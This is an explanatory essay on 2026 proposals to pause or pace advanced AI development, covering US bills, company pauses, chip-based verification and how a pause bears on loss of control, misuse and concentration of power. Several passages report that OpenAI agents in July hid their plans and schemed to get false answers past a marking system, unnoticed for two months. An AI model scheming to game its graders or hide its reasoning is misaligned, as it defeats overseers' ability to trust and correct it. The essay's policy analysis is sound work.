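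American lawmakers Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development in the United States in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from early September 2026. The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The regulator could also order a dangerous system taken off the internet or disabled, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports.

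The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their earlier summary includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, they described AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A court could plausibly find that some current models match people at a broad range of tasks, so the earlier wording might have outlawed products already on sale. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, however it performs on ordinary tasks.

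One weakness of the temporary pause is how it would end. A government opposed to regulation could leave the department without staff, and the pause would continue indefinitely. A government that wanted to end the pause could approve weak rules within weeks. Neither is likely soon, since the bill was still in committee in early November and will lapse when the current Congress ends.

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The moratorium would last until a comprehensive AI law expressly ended it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill would stop American computing power from growing, but companies could keep training models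 in their existing data centres.

### Proposals to slow down

Since the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, "pacing" has become the AI industry's usual word for slowing down without stopping. In June, Anthropic had suggested that the world needed "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause development, though Scientific American found the idea short on specifics.

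By November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. The blogger thezvi points out that the first reason seems to assume America would stop alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Sanders' office quotes Amodei as saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, but this falls short of supporting a pause. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in January and said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing.

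Amodei's plan of 30 November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) summarises its five parts in a newsletter, *AI*. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do. A waiting period would limit AI-led research, and capability thresholds would stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety and security hadn't kept up.

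The newest idea is a waiting period. *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, an article in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, describes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. The company could still use its previous model for research during the wait, so AI-led research would continue with a slightly weaker model. A company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significant", so the agency would have to judge their combined effect.

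Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waits are too short. He told TechCrunch, in remarks Common Dreams quoted, that nothing in the plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". He is probably right about the 60-day minimum, but an agency willing to extend the wait could turn it into a real pause on AI-led research. The thresholds could also halt a company completely. Amodei rejects a pause in general, but his plan would let a regulator pause a particular model for as long as its safeguards were inadequate.

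Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, doubt that regulators can make such decisions, because nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would have let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Once Congress has a bill that contains Amodei's five parts, it will be easy to see whether Anthropic fights for it.

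OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that a cap on the intelligence of models had already been much discussed at a conference in Berkeley in early October.

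OpenAI would set its limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower scores are better. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If those figures use natural logarithms, such a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half.

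The number depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and the values of −log *p* add up to 700 for each. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their models score 0.70 and 0.56, and the second seems much further ahead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a simple per-token limit first.

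Dividing by the number of characters would mostly fix this. But perplexity would still miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

The table places the main proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What stops | Who stops | What ends the halt | Who checks | Type |
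|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | All laboratories | Time: at least six months | Not settled | Pause |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus and public support | Not settled | Pause of unlimited length |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ calculations, and related research | Countries that join | Safe conditions for development | Inspectors who track chips | Pause |
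| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Superintelligence for good, advanced development for now | Developers in the US | A working regulator with rules | New federal department | Ban and pause |
| Waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Companies near the frontier | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Agency and embedded evaluators | Pacing |
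| Safety thresholds, November 2026 | Training or deployment without matching safeguards | Companies near the frontier | Better safeguards | Government or licensed testers | Pacing, with possible halts |
| OpenAI's limits, November 2026 | Models beyond an agreed capability | Companies under a shared standard | Better safeguards, starting with monitoring | Not settled | Pacing, with possible halts |

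### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI's first pause of the year was narrow. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra*. Six days after restarting that run, it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

The September pause was broader, covering internal use as well as training. OpenAI said it would halt "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Inference means running a finished model. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

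OpenAI kept selling its existing products throughout its September pause, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Its 30 November statement gives no end date for the pause, so outsiders can't work out how much training time OpenAI gave up. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors only in November, so none were there to confirm what had stopped.

Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks, rather than interrupting a run already under way. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims are to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei, the CEO, says no incident prompted the decision, and he may extend the delay.

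Anthropic is using the delay for work that should remain useful after it ends. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. Mathur reports that the company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

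The company has also adopted a shorter version of Amodei's waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. That exemption is sensible but hard to apply, because techniques for making models follow instructions have also made them much more useful. Parekh notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

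Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. The timing limited the commercial cost because customers already had new models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding back internal and commercial launches has led to "costly delays". Investors didn't seem worried by the latest delay, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced it.

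Neither company stopped looking for better ways to train models. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments while it waits. This work is meant to make the next model better aligned, but some of it could also make the model more capable. The pauses of 2026 therefore affected particular runs and models, while much of AI development continued.

### How inspectors could check

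Some pauses are much easier to verify than others. Anyone can see whether a company has put a new model on sale. A halt to data-centre construction is also fairly easy to check, because the largest sites are visible from space. A pause on training or internal use is harder to verify, because both happen on computers that outsiders never see.

Anthropic's loose model for a global pause was the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors from each country counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction and continuously monitored the gates of one factory. Training runs are much harder to count than missiles, but inspectors could count the chips that training requires.

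Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so a treaty body could start at the factories, recording every new chip and where it went. The next step is to check that the chips stay where their owners say they are. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Amodei supports this bill and two others on chips.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The owner would keep a full record of each training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it to check that the result matched the fingerprints. A large hidden run would leave fingerprints that matched no declared run. Nobody has tried this across whole countries, and older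 chips might need new software or replacement.

A compute limit makes inspection manageable because small groups of chips can't reach it quickly. MIRI's treaty would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 1,000 chips would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about 29 days, while 16 chips would need about five years. Inspectors could therefore ignore very small clusters at first and concentrate on data centres.

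Chip inspections would do little to enforce a waiting period, because an agent that designs a better training method may use the same chips in the same way as one that writes accounting software for a customer. Telling them apart requires reading their instructions and results, which requires access to the company. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. They are much better placed than a satellite to notice if Anthropic breaks its 14-day rule. But evaluators who depend on a company's permission can't enforce a law against it, so a legal waiting period would need evaluators the company couldn't remove.

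A training limit also works only if most countries with large data centres take part. If one stayed out, developers could move their training there, so chip exporters would have to refuse to supply that country.

### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

A compute limit restricts how many calculations a developer may use, but researchers keep finding ways to get more from each calculation. If training becomes *g* times as efficient every year, a developer needs only 1/*g* as much compute to repeat the previous year's result. After *t* years, a run that uses the whole limit can achieve what would have required *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times as much compute when the limit began. With *g* = 3, that factor is 3² = 9 after two years.

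A regulator would have to divide the limit by nine to keep it as strict as it was at the start. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³. Inspectors would also have to watch much smaller groups of chips, because sixteen chips that originally needed five years to train a forbidden model could train an equally capable one in about seven months.

The value of *g* is quite uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given result in pretraining halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of about five to 14 months.

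| Time for required compute to halve | Value of *g* | Worth of a run at the limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.3 times as much |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 8 times as much |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 28 times as much |

Even this range may be too narrow for a law written now. The estimate leaves out improvements in reinforcement learning and in how models reason after training, which suggests that total progress is faster. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the historical gains depended on large scale, and that small models improved much more slowly. A strict limit would keep models small, so *g* might fall under the limit.

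AI-led research could make the problem far worse. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that software progress might become ten times faster once AI can fully automate AI research. If *g* had been 3, one year would then bring ten years of progress, and a training run at the compute limit would match one using about 59,000 times as much compute a year earlier. The speaker warns that bottlenecks such as the cost of experiments might prevent this, and a compute limit would make that bottleneck worse. Still, a lawmaker who wants a compute limit to last has a strong reason to restrict AI-led research as well.

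A fixed limit would still slow development. The same talk includes a guess that software has driven about half of recent AI progress and additional compute the other half. If that is right, freezing the size of training runs would roughly halve the speed of progress, so a law that called this a moratorium would only pace development. To pause it, a regulator would have to lower the limit regularly or restrict the research that raises *g*. Lowering the limit seems better because inspectors can count chips, while a ban on research would have to cover anyone able to do such research on a small computer.

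## How would a pause change each of the three risks?

A pause affects models that don't exist yet, so it helps most with dangers that grow as models improve and least with harm people can already do with existing models.

This section compares the three risks under the same hypothetical pause. On 1 January 2027, every country with large data centres would stop training models more capable than today's best, and inspectors could confirm it. Today's best are roughly Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are level on Epoch AI's general index of capability, according to thezvi's *AI #195*. Companies could still sell these models, use them for research and train others up to the same level. This pause is much milder than MIRI's draft treaty.

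In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing good effectively, hosted a debate on pausing AI. Most participants already thought advanced AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would make it less so. The best-known argument against a pause came from Nora Belrose, an AI researcher. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, has since made a careful case for one.

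### Loss of control: time for research

A pause delays the systems that people might be unable to stop. Carlsmith notes that safety research takes time. At each stage of development, people have to learn how to control the next stage's models, and they will fail if competition doesn't leave them enough time. He complains that many opponents of restraint accept that this could happen but have no plan for it.

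Extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Suppose controlling the next generation of models takes six years of research at the current pace. Suppose also that researchers can do three years of that work on existing models but need stronger models to test ideas for the rest. A one-year pause would then leave five years of work, and a three-year pause would leave three. A fourth year would add very little, because the remaining work requires models that the pause prohibits anyone from training.

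If the research needs *W* years and a share *s* of it is possible now, then during a pause of *t* years researchers complete *t* or *sW* years of work, whichever is smaller. The table shows how much work remains for three values of *s* when *W* is six years.

| Length of pause | A third possible now | Half possible now | Five sixths possible now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years left | 5 years left | 5 years left |
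| 3 years | 4 years left | 3 years left | 3 years left |
| 5 years | 4 years left | 3 years left | 1 year left |
| 8 years | 4 years left | 3 years left | 1 year left |

Nobody knows the real share, but the first year is equally useful in all three columns, so people who disagree about how long a pause should last could still agree to start one. Hiring more researchers would get the possible work done faster, which means the pause would be useful for less time, but it wouldn't make more of the work possible.

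Belrose (2023) argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the share is small. Researchers learn by trying something on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and a pause stops them from doing this with new models. Belrose's evidence is the period before OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They mostly produced theory and small experiments, and MIRI, which led much of that work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose expects a pause to bring back those conditions and allow plausible but false ideas to become accepted because nobody can test them.

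This argument was stronger in 2023, when the proposal was to stop at GPT-4. Belrose considered GPT-4 about as well aligned as it could be, so researchers would have had little left to learn from it. They can learn far more from today's models. During a pause, they could spend years finding out why OpenAI's agents hid their plans in July, how to stop training from rewarding such behaviour, and how to keep a model's written reasoning readable. They still couldn't test whether their methods work on a system much more capable than the people overseeing it.

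Belrose also argued that the research would go well without a pause. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly, a little at a time, towards whatever scores well. A secret plot against people doesn't help a model score well, so Belrose expected training to weaken it.

Some bad behaviour, however, does help a model score well. The July agents schemed to get false answers past a marking system, and training would tend to strengthen that scheming if it worked. Belrose's argument is some reassurance about models with hostile aims unrelated to their tasks, but very little about reward hacking.

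Some participants in the 2023 debate preferred a conditional pause, which begins only when tests show that a model has dangerous abilities. Pausing later gives researchers better models to study, and more people would support stopping a model that has already failed a test. The drawback is that somebody has to build the dangerous model first and then notice the danger, and OpenAI went two months without noticing what its agents were doing.

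### Combining restraint with research

Carlsmith accepts much of the point about feedback. He supports restraint but disagrees with advocates who want to give up on technical safety research and campaign only for a ban. He thinks the time gained should mainly be used for research on real AI systems, and that AI will have to do much of it because human researchers are scarce and slow.

A halt would therefore have to leave enough computing power for existing models to work on safety. People would also have to check the results, since GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the July attack was often wrong and overconfident.

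Carlsmith doubts that a single long pause is the right design. He would prefer a series of gates, with a new decision at each level of capability. In the example above, researchers would after three years have finished the work that existing models allow. Regulators could then approve one slightly stronger model in a guarded facility, researchers could do the work it made possible, and regulators would decide again.

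He also offers a way to judge how long to wait. Delay would postpone any cures for disease and protection from other dangers that safe superintelligence would bring. He puts an average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

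Suppose research on existing models lowers that risk by two points a year for three years and then stops lowering it. Pausing for each of the first three years easily passes Carlsmith's test, but pausing for a fourth fails it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, also concludes that a delay of a few years is about the most that makes sense. Carlsmith gives weight to future generations and would accept a somewhat longer delay. Both calculations depend on how fast the risk falls, which nobody can measure yet.

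### The jump when a pause ends

Belrose's second objection is that developers could suddenly train much stronger models when the pause ends, because chips would keep improving while training stood still. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Belrose thinks nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, because people have less time to spot a fault and can't use a well-tested earlier model to help check the new one.

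Over three years, better chips alone give a factor of only about 2.3. Better training methods give a factor of about 23 if the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, and the two together give about 52. Carlsmith expects research to slow during a pause, since developers would run fewer large experiments. If methods improved at half the usual rate, the combined factor would be about 11.

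A regulator could spread this out over four steps of about 2.7 times each, which together make up the factor of 52. With six months of testing after each step, the process would take two years. Belrose replies that real governments are unlikely to manage a careful timetable, because the decision would become a political fight with little connection to the state of the research.

That worry has a historical precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the following month it set off the most powerful bomb ever tested. Before a halt on AI begins, countries should therefore agree in the treaty on the steps for lifting the limit, while nobody yet knows who will be ahead when the halt ends.

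### Misuse: today's abilities keep spreading

For misuse, the pause sets an upper limit on how much a model can help an attacker do harm. It doesn't recall models that have already been released, and other developers can keep training until they reach the limit.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The table uses that lag to show which closed models the best open-weight model would match at the time of the halt, with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, as the frontier model.

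| Date | Without a halt | With a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2027 | Those of August to November 2026 | Those of August to November 2026 |
| Mid-June 2027 | Those of November 2026 to February 2027 | Those of November 2026 |
| Mid-December 2027 | Those of May to August 2027 | Those of November 2026 |
| Mid-December 2028 | Those of May to August 2028 | Those of November 2026 |

So until the spring of 2027, the halt would do almost nothing to hold back attackers who use open-weight models. By the end of that year, they would be six to nine months behind where they would have been without it, and a year later 18 to 21 months behind. These dates assume the lag stays the same. It might shrink, because developers who can't build something better would have more reason to copy what exists. A treaty could also forbid publishing the weights of models near the limit, which would slow their spread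 but wouldn't prevent theft.

The spread would continue after open models caught up. Models that fit on a home graphics card have matched the frontier within about a year, so by late 2027 an attacker might not need to rent a server. Belrose points out that better hardware also improves existing models, because they can consider more ideas and check more of their work for the same money. So defenders should prepare for today's models running with much more computing power.

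A pause would give defenders a mostly fixed set of flaws to work through. Suppose today's best model can find 1,000 flaws in a company's software, and the company can fix 100 a month. With a pause, it finishes in ten months. Without one, suppose a stronger model appears every four months and finds another 500 flaws. The company fixes only 400 in that time, so it falls further behind with every release. Real software also gains new flaws as people change it, but during a pause the company at least has a chance of catching up.

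Hospitals and councils, which need the most time for repairs, benefit most, provided that somebody pays for the work.

The effect on biological weapons is less certain. A halt could keep a serious danger from appearing if today's models give little practical help with making a pathogen, but if they already give a skilled person a lot of help, the danger will spread anyway. Carlsmith treats this as a reason to pause earlier, before such abilities become common. An exemption for narrow scientific models needs care, because a tool for designing proteins may help with toxins as well as medicines. DNA screening would still be necessary in every version of the halt.

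### Concentration of power: a smaller lead, but the same owners

A halt could prevent one developer or government from pulling so far ahead that nobody could restrain it, because competitors would catch up with the frontier and nobody could move past it. Carlsmith notes that even a country unconvinced by worries about loss of control might join so that it no longer had to fear a rival using AI to gain military supremacy.

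A pause would leave governments and employers with the power that today's AI already gives them. A government could still use today's models to search data it had bought about its citizens, and a president could still order drones that run on existing software. Employers could go on replacing staff for years, because most companies have barely begun to use what today's models can do. Legislatures would have time to deal with these problems, but leaders could use that time to build the automated forces that legislatures ought to restrict.

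The effect of a pause on companies is harder to predict. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the leading firms may be interested in a slowdown more because they are spending money so quickly than because of safety. That is plausible, because if competitors had to stop too, each firm could spend less on training without falling behind.

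Others fear a government-backed cartel. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats a claim by the investor Marc Andreessen that Biden officials told him AI would be a business of two or three big companies working closely with the government. This is his own account of private meetings, but a badly designed halt could create such a cartel.

How a pause affects concentration of power depends on what the rule limits. If anyone may train models up to today's frontier, smaller companies can catch up, and the leaders lose the advantage of having the best model, though they would keep their customers, data centres and money. If only a few approved companies may train large models at all, the pause protects them from all other competitors. An exemption for safety research that let the leaders study stronger models in private would be worse still, because it would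 give them exclusive access to those models.

### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

A pause also gives power to whoever enforces it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, disagreed about this at the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November. Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exemptions for narrow models such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling access to existing models while they fixed security flaws and helped repair critical infrastructure. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

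Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Belrose had raised a similar fear in 2023, citing Matthew Barnett's worry that a pause could become indefinite. On this view, a global authority strong enough to keep every country from building AI might become a permanent tyranny.

The usual reply is that inspectors can watch machines instead of people. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that stopping AI is possible if governments target the chips. An inspector can count chips in a warehouse without reading anybody's messages, much as a nuclear inspector can check a reactor without following the people nearby.

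This works as long as dangerous training needs a large data centre. Better methods could change that, and Carlsmith calculated how quickly. If the leaders pause and the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, a rogue project with 10% of a leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. The table repeats his calculation for both ends of Epoch AI's range.

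| Rogue project's share of a leader's compute | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

A halt would probably slow progress and so lengthen these times, but AI-led research could shorten them. Once a small group of chips is enough, inspectors have to look for hidden research as well as data centres. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out such research extremely frightening, and much worse than anything needed to control compute. He still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident in a compute-based halt for at least a few years.

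A less optimistic estimate comes from antra, a contributor to the AI research group Anima Labs. In a conversation published in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), antra argues that governments could prevent covert training for three or four years at most, and probably less, because so much untracked compute already exists. This is an informal guess, but it is fairly close to Carlsmith's figures.

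Hodak's objection is therefore weak against a pause of two or three years but strong against one that has to last for decades. Hendrycks asked for an indefinite pause, so he needs to answer the objection. He could propose a pause that ends before enforcement requires watching researchers, or accept that people will gradually find ways around it.

### How a temporary pause becomes permanent

Governments often extend temporary measures. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months. Within months, parliament voted to close all the country's reactors, and the last ones shut in 2023. But some temporary halts do end. In 1974, biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met the following February, agreed on safety conditions and allowed most of the work to resume.

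The biologists could say what a safe experiment looked like, which AI researchers can't yet do for a much more capable model. If a pause can end only once safety is proven, it may never end. Carlsmith warns against such standards because other dangers continue during the pause. He would instead weigh the benefits of each further delay against its drawbacks.

Another problem with international approval is that rival countries may have no neutral regulator. Within one country, a developer can show its secrets to such a regulator, as an aircraft manufacturer does. But if American officials submitted the details of a new model to a body with Chinese staff, they would expect those details to reach Beijing, where a secret project might use them. Countries may therefore find it easier to agree to stop than to agree to start again. Pooling everything in a shared project would avoid this problem but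 concentrate power in that project.

Politics could also prevent a restart. The writer antra thinks "politics make anything like unpausing virtually impossible", and that people who expect this will prepare to cheat from the beginning. Part of the reason antra opposes a pause is that antra sees some good in futures where people have lost power to AI, a view many readers won't share. But the prediction about politics doesn't depend on that view, and the German example supports it.

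A halt could instead expire after three years unless the member countries voted to renew it. Officials who wanted to keep their powers would then have to make their case in public. The drawback is that one hostile government might block renewal while the danger remained. Expiry should lead to the stepwise increases described above, because removing the limit all at once would cause the jump that Belrose fears. Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies.

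### If one company pauses alone

A single company can pause without a treaty or inspectors, which avoids most of the danger from enforcement. Carlsmith distinguishes between a company that uses up its lead and one that drops out of the race. A company three months ahead can spend six weeks on safety and still be ahead, but if it stops for a year, others will overtake it.

Anthropic's present delay is of the first kind. Smaller internal experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time, UA.News reports. According to KTVU, Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop, which would mean dropping out, if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

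A pause by one company reduces the risk of losing control of its own next model but leaves everyone exposed to its competitors' models. It helps more if the company publishes what it learns. It does little to prevent misuse, because attackers will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. As for concentration of power, the pause may let a less careful company take the lead. A short pause by a leading company is still worthwhile when the company has specific work to finish, such as securing its weights, but it can't replace a limit that applies to every company.

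### If one country pauses alone

Most of Belrose's predictions assume that some countries keep developing AI during a pause. Developers in the pausing country might secretly rent computers abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety could work remotely for foreign companies, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. As those countries caught up, pressure to lift the pause would grow, so the pause would be less likely to end gradually. A government might even threaten to attack a foreign data centre.

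If the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers could reach today's frontier in six to 12 months. American researchers would gain that much time, but the next dangerous system might come from a country they couldn't inspect. Misuse could get worse, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. American defenders would lose the head start they now get from restricted access to stronger closed models. Power would move from one government to another. Carlsmith takes this drawback seriously and thinks some advocates of restraint have been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule.

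Countries can still have good reason to hold back if their rivals do too. Carlsmith gives an example in which your country has a 50% chance of causing human extinction if it builds superintelligence first. The chance of extinction is 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival races, racing looks better than letting it win. But if the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which few governments should want, even for the chance to dominate the world.

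Each country's best choice in this example depends on what it expects the other to do, so assuming that the other will cheat can cause the race. The numbers are invented, and a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race whatever its rival does. Still, a country can reduce its own risk by offering a halt that starts only when the other side joins and inspections begin, because it gives up nothing if the other side refuses.

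The table returns to the international halt and sets out what it would do about each risk.

| Risk | What the pause does | What it leaves untouched | What must accompany it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Delays more dangerous systems and gives researchers time | Faults in existing models, and research that needs stronger ones | Public funding and compute for safety research, and a stepwise plan for lifting the limit |
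| Misuse | Caps the worst capability and gives defenders a nearly fixed target | Published and stolen weights, and the spread of today's abilities | Money for repairs, early access for defenders, and DNA screening |
| Concentration of power | Stops any developer or country from pulling far ahead | Existing surveillance, automated weapons and market power | Limits on the enforcers, an expiry date, and laws on surveillance and the use of force |
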